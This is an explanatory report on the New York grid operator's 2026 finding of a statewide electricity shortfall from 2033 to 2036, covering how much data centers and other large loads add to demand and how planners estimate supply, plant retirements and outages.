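# New York's forecast power shortfall of 2033 to 2036 and the part data centers play in it

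## What New York's grid operator announced and how grid planning works

The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO) is the non-profit that runs New York State's high-voltage grid and wholesale power markets and plans for the grid's reliability. Every two years it publishes a Reliability Needs Assessment, a study of whether the grid will meet its reliability rules four to ten years ahead. NYISO released the latest one on November 18, 2026, dated the day before. For the first time in these studies, it found that the state as a whole would not have enough supply.

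NYISO declared three needs, according to Headwaters Wire's *New York grid operator identifies statewide supply shortfall beginning in 2033* (2026). The statewide need starts at about 225 megawatts (MW) in 2033 and grows to about 1,850 MW in 2036. The other two are local, in New York City and the Lower Hudson Valley, and both begin in 2032. Some headlines seem to conflict because they use different start dates. CBS News' *New York's power grid operator warns of possible electricity shortfall by 2032* (2026) uses the local date, while Walton's *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033* (2026) uses the statewide one.

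NYISO has projected shortfalls before, but those were mostly downstate, as Post Journal's *ISO projects statewide power shortfall for first time* (2026) pointed out. In the previous assessment, NYISO (2024) found a violation of the rules in New York City, starting in 2033, and warned of growing risks elsewhere. In *2026 RNA*, a set of slides that NYISO's planners showed to industry representatives in July, Popa and Burrell (2026) explained that the earlier needs came from limits on the power lines inside the state. The new shortfall comes from too little supply across the whole state, so new lines between upstate and downstate cannot fix it. The preliminary figures in the slides for the statewide gap were 225 MW and 1,850 MW, and the months of review that followed did not change them.

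NYISO attributes the gap to rising demand, much of it from planned data centers and factories, and to old power plants that may fail or close. The headline figures don't show how much of the gap is due to data centers.

### Megawatts, peaks and reserves

A megawatt measures the rate at which a plant is producing electricity, or a customer is using it, at a given moment. A megawatt-hour is the amount of electricity that one megawatt provides over an hour, so a data center that draws a steady 100 MW uses 2,400 megawatt-hours in a day. Households are billed for the amount they use, but reliability planners worry mostly about the rate, because the grid stores little electricity and supply has to match demand from second to second. New York could have ample electricity over a year and still run short for a few hours on a hot evening.

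Planners therefore concentrate on peak demand, the highest level demand reaches in a year or a season. New York's annual peak comes in summer, when air conditioners run hardest. Winter is a growing concern, and NYISO (2026) named rising winter demand and fuel constraints among the main trends it sees.

Because a large plant or line can fail without warning, operators hold operating reserves beyond the supply needed to meet the peak. These are resources that can deliver extra power, or cut demand, within ten or thirty minutes. For the summer of 2026, NYISO expected to have 34,615 MW available against a forecast peak of 31,578 MW, according to Oil & Energy's *New York Electric Grid Faces Narrow Reliability Margin Heading Into Summer* (2026). The difference is about 3,000 MW, but the New York State Reliability Council, which sets the state's own reliability rules, requires 2,620 MW of reserves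 under normal conditions. That left a margin of 417 MW, the lowest in recent history. For comparison, 225 MW is less than one percent of that forecast peak, and 1,850 MW is about six percent.

*New York faces looming power shortage as data centre demand surges* (2026), a Bloomberg account of the November announcement carried by Business Standard, similarly describes the statewide gap as supply falling short of demand plus required reserves. That is a fair description of the problem, but NYISO calculates the 225 MW figure with a probability model, not by subtraction. In the model, operators may use up some of their reserves before a failure is counted. The figure also assumes capacity that never breaks down, so New York would need more than 225 MW of real plants to fill the gap.

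The location of supply also matters because the lines between areas of the state can carry only a limited amount of power. A spare plant in Buffalo can't help Brooklyn once the lines between them are full. NYISO divides the state into eleven load zones, lettered A to K, and forecasts demand for each, according to the Reliability Council (NYSRC, 2026). Zone A is the far west, around Buffalo, zone J is New York City, and zone K is Long Island. For planning purposes, the Lower Hudson Valley covers zones G to J, so it includes New York City. The two areas' local needs therefore overlap, and adding them together would count much of the same shortage twice.

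### What NYISO controls

NYISO owns no power plants or transmission lines. NYISO's *Power Trends 2026* (2026) lists its main duties as operating the bulk grid, administering the wholesale markets and planning for the long term. NYISO decides from minute to minute which plants run, but it cannot order anyone to build one.

NYISO uses prices instead. In one of its markets, plants sell capacity, which is a commitment to be available, separately from the electricity itself. The market trades what NYISO calls unforced capacity, which is a plant's capacity adjusted for outages and other limits, so a plant that often breaks down has less to sell. Each year the Reliability Council studies how large a reserve margin the state needs for the year ahead. This arrangement helps keep existing plants available next summer, but it does much less to guarantee that a new one will be running in 2033.

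NYISO argues that competitive markets are still the best way to get plants built. It says prices show developers where supply is worth most, and developers carry the financial risk instead of electricity customers. NYISO runs those markets, so it is not a neutral judge of them.

NYISO's strongest power is over existing plants. An owner who wants to close one must give notice, and NYISO can delay the closure. *Updates on NYISO's Comprehensive System Planning Process* (Popa and Tawde, 2026) gives the example of Danskammer, a plant in the Lower Hudson Valley whose owner asked to close it on August 1, 2026. NYISO ruled that the plant may not close before January 15, 2027 unless enough replacement supply is already in service. If the need persists, NYISO may sign a reliability must-run agreement, a contract that keeps a plant available during the search for a replacement.

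### The planning cycle

NYISO's reliability planning runs on three recurring studies, which Popa and Tawde describe.

| Study | How often | Years ahead | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-Term Assessment of Reliability | Every quarter | 1 to 5, with a focus on 1 to 3 | Catching near-term problems, such as a plant about to close |
| Reliability Needs Assessment | Every two years, in even years | 4 to 10 (now 2030 to 2036) | Finding long-term violations of the reliability rules |
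| Comprehensive Reliability Plan | Every two years, after the needs assessment | All 10 (next, 2027 to 2036) | Setting out how the grid will stay reliable |

The quarterly study can lead to action within months. In October 2025 NYISO (2025) reported violations in New York City and on Long Island, which the American Public Power Association said would start in the summer of 2026. NYISO asked for solutions on November 10 and received proposals on January 9. As part of the outcome for New York City, two sets of old generators on barges, Gowanus and Narrows, had to keep running until enough new supply arrived. Their owner withdrew its notices to close them in April 2026.

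The needs assessment takes longer. NYISO starts with the load and capacity data it publishes each year in its Gold Book and builds a base case, a single set of assumptions about demand, plants and lines. A proposed plant or line goes into the base case only if it meets NYISO's inclusion rules, which screen out projects too uncertain to count on. For the 2026 study, staff settled the assumptions in April and May and ran the main analysis over the summer. They presented preliminary results on July 23, partly so that companies could report changes in their projects before NYISO declared any needs.

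When NYISO declares a need, it invites competing proposals and requires the responsible utilities to prepare a regulated fallback. The Comprehensive Reliability Plan then records how the state will stay within the reliability rules. NYISO (2025) released the most recent plan, covering 2025 to 2034, in November 2025. That plan already described the grid as at an inflection point, with large loads growing quickly, plants aging and too few new plants that operators can turn on when needed.

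That plan also led NYISO to reconsider its methods. NYISO (2026) reported that it was discussing changes to its planning practices with stakeholders before the 2026 assessment began, and in February it brought them a detailed proposal for revising the process (NYISO, 2026). Under the existing rules, NYISO declares a need based on a single base case, so the choice of assumptions is unusually important.

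### Two tests

NYISO checks the base case in two ways. The resource adequacy check tests whether the system has enough total supply to serve all its customers at all times, allowing for expected outages. The transmission security check tests whether the grid can suddenly lose a major line or plant without cutting off customers. A grid with enough total supply can still fail this second check. The statewide need is a failure of resource adequacy, while the needs in New York City and the Lower Hudson Valley are failures of transmission security.

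### What "Reliability Need" means

NYISO formally declares a Reliability Need when it finds a violation, or potential violation, of the reliability criteria in the base case, according to Popa and Burrell. The criteria come from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, its regional counterpart for the Northeast, and the state's Reliability Council. For resource adequacy, the limit is an average of 0.1 days a year on which the modeled grid cannot meet all demand, which the industry usually calls one day in ten years.

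A need declared for 2033 therefore means that the estimated risk exceeds the limit, not that blackouts are predicted for that year. In the preliminary July results, the average for 2033 was 0.115 days, or roughly one day in nine years, slightly above the limit of one day in ten years. The 2036 average was 0.596 days, about six times the limit and much harder to dismiss. Both figures are averages across many simulated versions of the year, and neither predicts a date for a blackout.

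Both results also assume that the base case comes true, and NYISO publishes them so that people will act before it does. For example, after NYISO found a deficiency, the Gowanus and Narrows barge plants stayed in service, so the actual system differed from the one in the study. When a declared need never turns into a shortage, it can be difficult to tell whether the forecast was bad or the warning was useful. A year without a declared need is not necessarily safe either, because the rule tolerates some risk. A severe heat wave or a run of plant failures could cause trouble well before 2033.

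### Whether the board has approved the assessment

On the day of the release, Headwaters Wire reported that NYISO's board of directors had not yet approved the assessment. Most of the other evidence suggests that the board had already voted. The schedule that Popa and Burrell showed in July put board approval before final publication, and the file NYISO posted in November has "Final" in its name. But *Upstate growth and winter fuel risks add urgency to New York's power planning* (2026), on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, still called the assessment a draft on November 15.

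The 2024 assessment followed the same order. NYISO's Management Committee, which represents market participants, passed the draft and recommended that the board approve it, according to RTO Insider's *NYISO Management Committee*. NYISO then published the approved version as final, according to RTO Insider's *NYSRC Installed Capacity Subcommittee*. Judging by the schedule and past practice, the board probably approved the 2026 report in mid-November as well, though the vote is unconfirmed. The remark about approval to come may be a description of the procedure written before the vote.

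The three findings are the same whether or not the board approves the assessment, but the schedule depends on its vote. After approval, NYISO asks for updates to the base case, then seeks solutions only for the needs that remain.

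## Estimating how much power new data centers will use

To build the base case, NYISO had to estimate the demand of new large loads, which are single customers that use very large amounts of power, such as data centers and chip factories. Most of these customers don't exist yet. *Upstate growth and winter fuel risks add urgency to New York's power* reported that, as of September 2026, 53 projects were seeking connections for more than 14,000 MW in total. That is about 44 percent of the statewide peak that NYISO forecast for summer 2026.

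NYISO expects far less than that to appear. Its base case counts about 2,700 MW of new large loads by 2036, roughly 1,700 MW from data centers and 1,000 MW from manufacturers, according to *When data centers use power could shape New York’s grid shortfall* (2026), an article from the same news site on the final assessment.

Power demand from data centers is harder to forecast than ordinary demand. Millions of households and shops change their power use slowly, and many of the errors in forecasting them cancel out. A developer can request as much power for one data center as a small city uses, and the data center may never open. *Forecasting for Large Loads* (2025), by the Energy Systems Integration Group, a non-profit association of grid specialists, treats demand from such large customers as a separate forecasting problem, which data centers make more uncertain.

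### The connection queue

Developers of large loads join NYISO's interconnection queue, a list of projects awaiting study. NYISO runs a system impact study for each project, which tests how the extra demand would affect the high-voltage network at that location. The local utility and the developer then work out which upgrades are needed, who pays for them and who builds them. NYISO does not approve, site or develop these projects, according to *Power Trends 2026*.

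The queue has grown quickly. The figure for the end of 2025 comes from JD Supra's *NYISO Considers Revisions to Large Load Interconnection Process*, and the averages were calculated by division.

| Date | Projects | Requested demand (MW) | Average per project (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6 | 1,045 | 174 |
| End of 2025 | 48 | about 12,000 | about 250 |
| May 1, 2026 | 51 | 12,670 | 248 |
| September 2026 | 53 | more than 14,000 | more than 260 |

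Between May and September the queue grew by a net two projects but by more than 1,300 MW. Either some very large projects joined, or developers already in the queue asked for more power.

Most of the projects are at an early stage. On May 1, 33 of the 51 had not finished the system impact study, and 20 of those were waiting for it to begin. Another 14 had an approved study, three had reached the more detailed facilities study that follows, and only one was under construction. Even so, NYISO described all 51 as seeking a connection by 2030. The base case assumes about a fifth as much demand in 2036 as the 51 projects would add.

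### From requested to expected demand

NYISO's planners judge each project separately. They consider whether it is mature enough to count, how fast its demand will grow, and whether it would be able and willing to use less power when the grid is strained. They often have to decide before the connection studies are complete.

NYISO's *2026 Gold Book Forecast Graphs* (2026) describes the baseline forecast as expected growth from certain projects in the queue, along with some effect from projects outside it. This approach lets planners use what they know about each site, but makes the 2,700 MW figure hard for outsiders to check.

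A request overstates demand in the early years even when the project is real. Developers ask for enough capacity to cover the most they might ever use, and a data center can take years to fill with equipment. PJM, which operates a neighboring grid that stretches from New Jersey to Illinois, adjusts for both. For its 2026 forecast, PJM (2026) assumed by default that a data center would use 70 percent of its final capacity, unless there was evidence for another figure, and would take at least 36 months to reach full demand. It also let only "firm" projects, which had formal commitments behind them, affect its capacity market.

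Under PJM's defaults, a hypothetical data center that requests 300 MW and opens at the start of 2030 would have an expected demand of 210 MW. If that demand grew evenly over three years, it would reach 70 MW at the end of 2030, 140 MW at the end of 2031 and 210 MW at the end of 2032. A planner who entered the full 300 MW from the first day would overestimate demand by 230 MW at the end of 2030, and still by 90 MW after the building had filled up.

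New England's grid operator makes similar cuts to requests for power, though it has far fewer projects to consider. Its first large-load forecast covered two projects that requested a total of 285 MW, according to New Project Media's *ISO-NE debut large-load forecast shows dearth of data center projects*. The operator discounted that total to reflect the projects' chance of completion and the power they would actually use, which left about 110 MW in the 2030s, or 39 percent of the request.

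New York's cut is deeper. If every project in the September queue went ahead and used 70 percent of the power it requested, demand would still be about 9,800 MW. Most of the reduction to 2,700 MW must therefore come from projects that NYISO left out or expects after 2036. NYISO may assume a different rate of use than PJM, but at 70 percent, 2,700 MW would correspond to about 3,900 MW of requests, or 28 percent of the queue.

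NYISO's forecasts show growth in large loads slowing by the mid-2030s. The analytics firm Modo Energy (2026) examined an earlier forecast in which large loads used 3.7 million megawatt-hours in 2025, 15.1 million by 2030 and 19.3 million by the mid-2030s, then leveled off. Nearly three quarters of that growth came by 2030. In the 2026 forecast, NYISO expects at most about 2,880 MW from the queue by 2040, little more than the base case has in 2036.

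The flattening may be caused more by the forecasting method than by a slowdown in the industry. Few developers would file a request today for a building they hope to open in 2038, so a forecast that starts from a list of projects tends to include too few in its later years. Its figures for those years could easily be too low, even if those for the early years are too high.

### What a different share of the queue would mean

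The base case includes 2,700 MW of new large loads, about 19 percent of the 14,000 MW in the September queue. Raising or lowering that share by ten percentage points would change the total by 1,400 MW, to 4,100 MW or 1,300 MW. Five or six projects of average size would use 1,400 MW if they ran at the full demand they requested.

The higher figure is plausible. In slides on its previous forecast, NYISO (2025) put large-load demand at 2,567 MW by 2035, but other scenarios had more than 4,000 MW. A difference of 1,400 MW is large compared with the 1,850 MW statewide gap in 2036, although an extra megawatt of demand does not always widen the gap by exactly a megawatt.

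The 19 percent combines the effects of project completion, actual power use and timing, and its numerator includes some demand from outside the queue, so it is not NYISO's estimate of how many projects will succeed. The share can also change when the forecast does not. In July, Popa and Burrell were already using a figure of about 2,700 MW, which was 21 percent of the queue as it stood in May. The share then fell because more developers had asked for power.

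### Data centers, cryptocurrency and factories

The 1,700 MW often called data center demand is NYISO's combined total for several kinds of computing. The draft assessment referred to "computational facilities", and the new users it listed included AI infrastructure, cryptocurrency mines and cloud computing centers. The total is therefore an upper limit on AI demand, although much of the public discussion treats all of it as AI demand.

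The mix of facilities affects grid reliability. A cryptocurrency mine can shut down at short notice and lose little beyond the coins it would have earned, but a cloud center that runs hospital records or bank payments can't. NYISO says that chip factories and many data centers have limited ability to cut their power use, and that planners must treat many large loads as firm demand, which the grid has to serve at all times.

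Sites can also change use. TeraWulf built a bitcoin mine at a former coal plant on Lake Ontario and has since leased space there for AI computing. A change like that could make the demand much harder to interrupt without changing the requested megawatts.

The best-known manufacturing project is Micron's memory-chip complex in Clay, near Syracuse. The 1,000 MW is a total for all manufacturers, so it does not show Micron's share. The queue has also included proposals for other advanced manufacturing and for hydrogen production, which uses a lot of electricity to split water.

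Most of the new demand is upstate. Large campuses need land, which is cheaper and easier to find there than around New York City. Upstate also has much of the state's low-cost generation, including the Niagara hydropower plant, and the lines that carry power south are often full, so a developer who wants hundreds of megawatts has good reason to build upstate.

Existing demand, by contrast, is mostly downstate. *2026 Gold Book Load Forecast Update* (Sealander, 2026) gives the forecast summer peak for each load zone, for use in the Reliability Council's 2027–2028 reserve study. Zones A to F, which cover upstate New York from Buffalo to Albany and the Canadian border, account for about 37 percent of the statewide peak. New York City and Long Island account for half.

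A few large customers can therefore greatly change an upstate zone's forecast. The forecast for Zone D, in the far north, rose 42 percent, from 659 MW in fall 2025 to 935 MW in the 2026 Gold Book. That accounted for nearly three quarters of the net statewide increase. Households don't add demand that quickly, so the likely cause is one or more large customers.

### The rest of the demand forecast

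New large loads account for 2,700 MW, or only about 8 percent, of the 32,024 MW statewide summer peak in the 2026 Gold Book forecast, which the 2027–2028 study uses.

Their share of annual electricity use is higher because they run day and night. Popa and Burrell gave the expected unserved energy for 2036 both in megawatt-hours and as a fraction of annual demand, which implies annual demand of about 173 million megawatt-hours. If the new large loads drew 2,700 MW around the clock, they would use about 24 million megawatt-hours a year, or 14 percent of that demand. The real figure would be somewhat lower because a data center's demand varies, but only slightly, and large loads add almost as much to the winter peak as to the summer one.

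NYISO bases its forecast of everyone else's demand on the economy, the weather and the equipment people use. It then subtracts further efficiency savings and the output of rooftop solar and other small generators on customers' premises. *2025 Preliminary Baseline Forecast* (Schuler, 2025) describes these steps for the previous edition of the forecast. Electric heating and electric vehicles add demand. NYISO also runs a low and a high case, which change several assumptions together.

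| Assumption | Low case | Baseline | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population in 2050 (19.9 million in 2025) | 17.9 million | 18.5 million | 19.7 million |
| Average annual growth of the state's economy | 0.9% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Homes heated mainly by electricity in 2050 (16% in 2025) | about 30% | about 50% | about 60% |
| Electric vehicles on the road in 2040 | about 2 million | about 4 million | about 5 million |
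| Large loads | Less growth than the baseline | Certain projects in the queue and some outside it | More projects added |

NYISO expects demand to grow even though population falls in all three cases, because people will heat and drive with electricity and big customers will arrive. The cases vary all of these factors at once, so the gap between the high and low cases reflects more than the uncertainty about data centers.

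Electric heating mainly affects winter demand. NYISO expects New York's winter peaks to rise faster than its summer peaks and eventually to exceed them. How fast that happens depends partly on state policy. Modo Energy considers electric vehicle adoption less exposed to politics than electric heating because it depends more on consumer choice. Peak demand also depends on when drivers charge. The low case assumes more managed charging, which shifts charging away from the hours of highest demand.

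Efficiency and rooftop solar reduce demand on the grid, and NYISO uses the same assumptions for both in all three cases. It expects customers to have more than 10,000 MW of solar panels by 2028 and more than 16,000 MW by 2050, based on the panels' rated output before losses in converting the power for household use. That capacity is large compared with a peak of 32,000 MW, but the panels produce little when supply is tightest. The Regional Plan Association, a planning non-profit for the New York area, noted in a review of *Power Trends 2026* that temperatures during the June 2025 heat wave stayed high into the evening, when operators could not rely on solar. Solar output is also lower in winter, and snow can cover the panels.

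The baseline peak also assumes fairly ordinary weather. Con Edison and Orange & Rockland, which serve the New York City area and the lower Hudson Valley, set their peak forecasts at the 67th percentile, so the weather would exceed that level in about one year in three. The other utilities use the 50th. NYISO puts the combined statewide forecast at the 57th percentile, so in any given year the summer is quite likely to be hotter than planned for. NYISO accounts for extreme weather separately when it calculates the risk of a shortage.

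### How the estimate could be too high or too low

A long queue can overstate future demand because some of the projects in it are speculative. Requesting a connection costs much less than building a data center, and a developer may join the queue before it has a tenant, financing or permits. Local politics can also stop a project, and some governments in the Finger Lakes have considered restricting data centers.

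Duplicate requests are harder to spot. A company that needs one data center may ask for power in New York, Ohio and Virginia and build only where it gets the best offer. Each grid operator sees a request that looks serious. PJM checked its requests against national projections, which can help expose this problem. If the regional forecasts add up to more data centers than the country is likely to build, some of them must be too high. PJM also reviewed the economic data in its model, because those data can already reflect some of the demand that a planner then adds project by project.

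NYISO's base case counts only a small share of the queue, which helps guard against overestimating demand but increases the risk of underestimating it. NYISO warned in its 2025 slides that data centers can come online much faster than new power plants. If several large projects that the base case leaves out go ahead together, the state may not have time to build supply for them. Overestimating demand can leave customers paying for plants and lines they don't need, but that cost usually takes longer to appear than a shortage.

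A forecast with the right statewide total can also put the demand in the wrong place. The preliminary July results show transformers at West Haverstraw and Oakdale overloaded at peak by summer 2031, mainly because of large loads and other planned changes to the grid. A project that moves to another county could relieve one transformer and overload another.

Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) warned that the national growth forecast for 2025 to 2030 could be too high or too low, because utility forecasters were still adapting to the surge in large loads.

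The best evidence of whether 2,700 MW is accurate will come from what developers do. Withdrawals, repeated delays and projects that stay in the early studies would suggest that it is too high, while signed commitments and construction at sites outside the base case would suggest that it is too low. Once a data center opens, its metered use is better evidence than the amount it requested. If it uses 90 percent of its request after one year, a forecast that assumed it would take three years to reach 70 percent was too low.

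The queue may become a better guide if the connection rules change. NYISO (2025) told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees it, that questions about the commission's authority over large-load connections had complicated reform. The commission has since issued a show-cause order on the subject. In July 2026, Gilbraith and Stuart presented NYISO's early ideas for new connection and planning procedures in *Large Load FERC Show Cause Order* (2026) and asked market participants for written comments.

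## Estimating how much supply will be available

NYISO estimates future supply by taking the plants that run today, adding the new projects it expects, and subtracting the plants it expects to close, fail or run out of fuel. It also limits how much power it assumes the state can get from its neighbors.

| Assumption | Amount | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| New solar, wind and storage | about 6,200 MW added | As each project enters service |
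| Planned retirements | 1,471 MW removed | As each plant closes, including 517 MW after 2030 |
| Old plants that may fail or close | about 2,600 MW removed by 2036 | 2032 to 2036 |
| Gas plants without guaranteed fuel | about 5,400 MW removed | Winter peaks only |
| Emergency imports | limit falls from 3,500 MW to 2,500 MW | 100 MW a year, starting in 2027 |

The retirement total comes from the final assessment, as reported by Headwaters Wire. The other figures are preliminary and come from Popa and Burrell's July presentation. The rows can't be added together to get the change in supply, because they measure different things. The 6,200 MW is the most that the new projects could produce, the 2,600 MW is an average expected loss, and the 5,400 MW is unavailable only in winter.

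### The plants New York has now

Power plants in New York had 37,420 MW of capacity for the summer of 2026, according to *Power Trends 2026*, NYISO's annual report. About two thirds of that capacity is in plants that burn gas or oil. The share that produces no emissions is 69 percent upstate, mostly from hydropower, nuclear and wind, and 4 percent downstate.

Since 2019 the state has gained 2,900 MW of generating capacity from new plants and upgrades, and lost 4,400 MW to closures. The net loss of 1,500 MW equals about 4 percent of today's capacity. The closures include the Indian Point nuclear plant, north of New York City, and many peakers, plants that run mainly when demand is highest. The additions exclude nearly 6,000 MW of solar panels that customers installed over the same period, because NYISO counts those as a reduction in demand.

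Spare supply also fell. A chart in *Power Trends 2026* covering 2018 to 2026 shows the summer margin falling from 2,227 MW to 417 MW. In *Report says New York’s energy grid is at a risky 'inflection point'*, Bullard (2026) described this as a drop of roughly 80 percent in energy reserves. The percentage is correct for the margin, but not for the reserves themselves.

NYISO puts much of the blame on state policy. Its examples include Danskammer, whose owner proposed a new gas plant of about 536 MW in 2018. The state denied the air permits in 2021 because the project conflicted with its legal limits on greenhouse gases. After a similar ruling, the owner of the Gowanus and Narrows barges withdrew a plan to replace them with newer gas equipment. Both proposals would have kept plants that can run on demand.

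### New solar, wind and storage

The base case includes about 6,200 MW of proposed projects, all of them solar, wind or storage. Their combined rated capacity is more than four times that of the planned retirements, but rated capacity is the most a project can produce under ideal conditions.

New York's land-based wind farms have a rated capacity of about 2,860 MW and produced 6.5 million megawatt-hours in 2025, roughly a quarter of what they would have produced at full power all year. This average is a poor guide to output when demand is highest. During the June 2025 heat wave, wind output dropped sharply while demand was near its peak, and operators had to rely more on plants they could turn on.

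Like rooftop panels, solar farms produce little on hot evenings and nothing on winter nights. Each new panel also helps less than the one before. Once solar covers much of the afternoon's demand, the riskiest hours move to the evening, when another panel makes no difference.

Batteries can supply power through the evening, but the longer a shortage lasts, the less of a battery's rated power planners can count on. A hypothetical 100 MW battery that stores 400 megawatt-hours can supply 100 MW for four hours, but only 50 MW throughout an eight-hour shortage. It then needs spare power to recharge before the next evening.

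The larger doubt is whether developers will finish these projects on time. Since 2019, 106 projects totaling 14,285 MW have completed NYISO's connection studies. Only 14 of them, totaling 4,561 MW, were under active construction when NYISO published its 2026 report. Both totals can include transmission lines, which carry power but don't generate it. Three such lines account for 2,550 MW of the 14,285 MW. If the 4,561 MW figure is a fair guide, at least 1,600 MW of the projects in the base case had probably not started construction.

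NYISO lists construction costs, interest rates, supply chains and permits as the usual obstacles to new supply. Changes in federal policy have added another. RTO Insider reported that planners assumed in an earlier quarterly study that the Empire Wind offshore project would enter service, even though the federal government had ordered construction to stop. Planners have no good way to estimate the odds of such a decision. Including the project makes the supply forecast depend on federal politics, but a forecast without it would ignore a real investment.

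The figure could also be too low. The 6,200 MW does not include new gas or nuclear plants, or projects that developers have yet to propose, and a ten-year forecast will always miss some of those.

### Planned closures

The final assessment removes 1,471 MW of plants whose closure is already planned. The best-documented of these are small gas plants with a combined capacity of 517 MW, owned by the New York Power Authority, a state-owned utility. Most are in New York City, so their loss matters most there.

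A law that the state passed with its 2023 budget requires the Power Authority to stop generating electricity at these plants by the end of 2030, so the base case treats them as retired from 2031. But the law lets a plant keep running if the grid needs it for reliability, if it provides emergency power, or if the replacement power would cause more than a minimal increase in pollution in a disadvantaged community.

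The first exception makes the assumption circular. NYISO assumes that the plants close, which contributes to the forecast shortfall, and the Power Authority would need such a forecast to justify keeping them open. RTO Insider reported that the authority has already said that changes in federal policy and the slow construction of clean replacements may alter its timetable. This is one of the supply assumptions most likely to change before 2033. NYISO still has good reason to make it, because if its plan counted on the exception, nobody would have a duty to replace the plants.

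The Gowanus and Narrows barges are also missing from the long-term forecast. *NY grid operator says peakers needed through 2029* (French, 2026) reported that NYISO had told the state that both plants should be allowed to run until 2029. That extension covers the near-term problem in New York City but ends before 2030, the first year the needs assessment examines. The barges have about 570 MW of capacity. If the 1,471 MW includes them, they and the Power Authority's plants make up nearly three quarters of it.

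### How the aging model works

Many other plants have no closing date but are very old. NYISO's *New York's Fossil-Fuel Fleet is Aging* (2025) reported that roughly 25 percent of the state's capacity was in fossil-fuel plants more than 50 years old. Some of these plants will probably close by 2036, but nobody knows which ones.

Before the 2026 assessment, NYISO added a statistical model that estimates the chance that a plant will retire for good. NYISO applies this estimate on top of the usual allowance for breakdowns. Altman (2026) explained the method to market participants in April, in *Reliability Planning Process Reforms*.

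The model starts with the share of each plant type's capacity that had retired by each age. Planners use these shares to set a threshold age for each type, which in the base case is the age by which 95 percent of that type's capacity had retired. Plants younger than the threshold do not count toward the risk.

Planners then estimate the risk of retirement at each age by dividing the capacity that retired at that age by the capacity that reached it. If 1,000 MW of steam plants reached age 65 and 60 MW retired that year, the risk at 65 would be 6 percent. NYISO smooths these figures into a curve that rises with age.

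Finally, NYISO applies the curve to each plant in New York. Every existing plant starts with a 100 percent chance of being in service, and each year's risk of retirement reduces that chance. NYISO multiplies the plant's capacity by its accumulated chance of having retired. It counts the resulting megawatts as unavailable only from 2032, the sixth year of the study, and only once the plant has reached the threshold age.

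Altman's example is a 64-year-old, 100 MW plant with a threshold age of 70. The table below follows it through the ten years. The annual risks are invented to show the arithmetic and are not NYISO's.

| Year | Age | Risk of retiring that year | Chance it is still in service | MW treated as unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 64 | 5% | 95% | 0 |
| 2028 | 65 | 5% | 90% | 0 |
| 2029 | 66 | 6% | 85% | 0 |
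| 2030 | 67 | 6% | 80% | 0 |
| 2031 | 68 | 7% | 74% | 0 |
| 2032 | 69 | 7% | 69% | 0 |
| 2033 | 70 | 8% | 63% | 37 |
| 2034 | 71 | 8% | 58% | 42 |
| 2035 | 72 | 9% | 53% | 47 |
| 2036 | 73 | 9% | 48% | 52 |

The plant goes from no effect in 2032 to a loss of 37 MW in 2033, although its risk of retiring rose by only one percentage point. The jump occurs because the risk accumulates from 2027 but the model doesn't include any of it until 2033. A real plant would either run or close, but the figure makes sense as an average over many old plants, some of which will close while others keep running.

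The same thing happens across the fleet in 2032, when every plant already past its threshold enters the count at once. In the preliminary results, the state's surplus fell from 1,200 MW in 2031 to 350 MW in 2032, the largest one-year fall from 2030 to 2036. Demand rose and assumed imports fell in the same year, so the aging model does not explain the whole drop. But the timing of the decline is partly due to NYISO's decision to start counting these plants in year six.

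The threshold matters even more. NYISO considered 90, 95 or 99 percent, and Altman called the threshold age the main control over how cautious the model is. In the example, the plant contributes 52 MW in 2036 with a threshold age of 70, but would contribute nothing with a threshold age of 74, even though it would probably have closed by then.

The model removes about 2,600 MW by 2036, more than the statewide shortfall of 1,850 MW. NYISO estimated that by 2028 more than 6,500 MW of New York's gas and steam turbines will be older than the age by which 95 percent of similar plants nationally had left service. If the model covers roughly the same group, NYISO is assuming that about 40 percent of it will be gone by 2036.

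### Whether the model expects too many closures

The strongest criticism comes from Potomac Economics, the firm that monitors NYISO's markets. Patton, LeeVanSchaick and Coscia (2025), in *MMU Comments on the NYISO’s 2025-2034 Comprehensive Reliability Plan*, argued that an earlier version of the method treated retirements as random events. Most plants close because they are losing money or cannot meet environmental limits, and few because they wear out beyond repair. When supply is tight, capacity prices rise, which gives owners a reason to fix old plants and keep them open. A model that ignores this will predict the most closures when owners are least likely to close plants.

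Old gas and oil steam plants have tended to stay in service longer in New York than in the country as a whole. In summer 2005, the state had 4,700 MW of these plants that were at least 40 years old, and 83 percent of that capacity was still in service twenty years later. Nationally, more than two thirds of similar plants retired between the ages of 40 and 60.

Losing 17 percent of capacity over twenty years means losing slightly less than 1 percent a year, while losing two thirds means losing more than 5 percent a year. At New York's rate, the 100 MW plant in the example would account for about 9 MW of lost supply after ten years, compared with 52 MW in the table. The 9 MW estimate is probably too low for a plant in its seventies, because most of the plants in the New York record were younger for much of the period. Still, the difference suggests that national data could overstate the risk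 by a wide margin.

Patton and colleagues also warned that the forecast could cause the problem it predicts. If NYISO arranges extra supply to cover closures that would not have happened, the surplus will push down capacity prices. Owners will then earn less and spend less on maintenance, and some plants that might have stayed open will close.

NYISO has since limited the method to the second half of the study period. But the main objection still applies, because the steps Altman described still depend only on a plant's age and type. They do not adjust for capacity prices or for why plants elsewhere closed.

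Some of the evidence on the other side also comes from the market monitor. Potomac Economics (2026) found that New York's older units ran for an average of 2,525 hours in 2025, 81 percent more than in 2019. They were out of service for 2,285 hours, or more than three months, up 29 percent from 2019. Most units can now stop for planned maintenance in only six months of the year, down from nine, because stopping in winter has become too risky.

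Nearly 2,000 MW of conventional plants are in what the firm calls harvest mode. Their owners do little maintenance and price the output so that the plants rarely run except at peak demand, which is a sensible way to earn capacity payments from plants they do not expect to keep. Old plants in New York have survived for a long time, but they are now working harder with less time for repairs, so the past twenty years may be a poor guide to how well they will hold up over the next ten.

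The risk appears real, and 2,600 MW seems a cautious estimate of it. The model is the assumption with the least direct evidence, because it is based on plants outside New York that faced different prices and rules.

### Ordinary breakdowns

Plants that stay open also break down. NYISO accounts for this with forced outage rates, which measure how often a plant is unavailable when the grid needs it. For its transmission security check, NYISO used to apply national average rates for each type of plant, but in the 2026 study it uses five-year averages from New York's zones.

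Local data should fit the state's plants better, but averages may not show how many plants fail together. Patton and colleagues observed that far more capacity was unavailable during the heat wave of June 23 to 25, 2025, than would be expected from the outage rates used in the capacity market. Extreme heat strains many old plants at once. If outages tend to come on the hottest days, a rate measured over a whole year will understate the risk at peak demand.

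### Gas supply in winter

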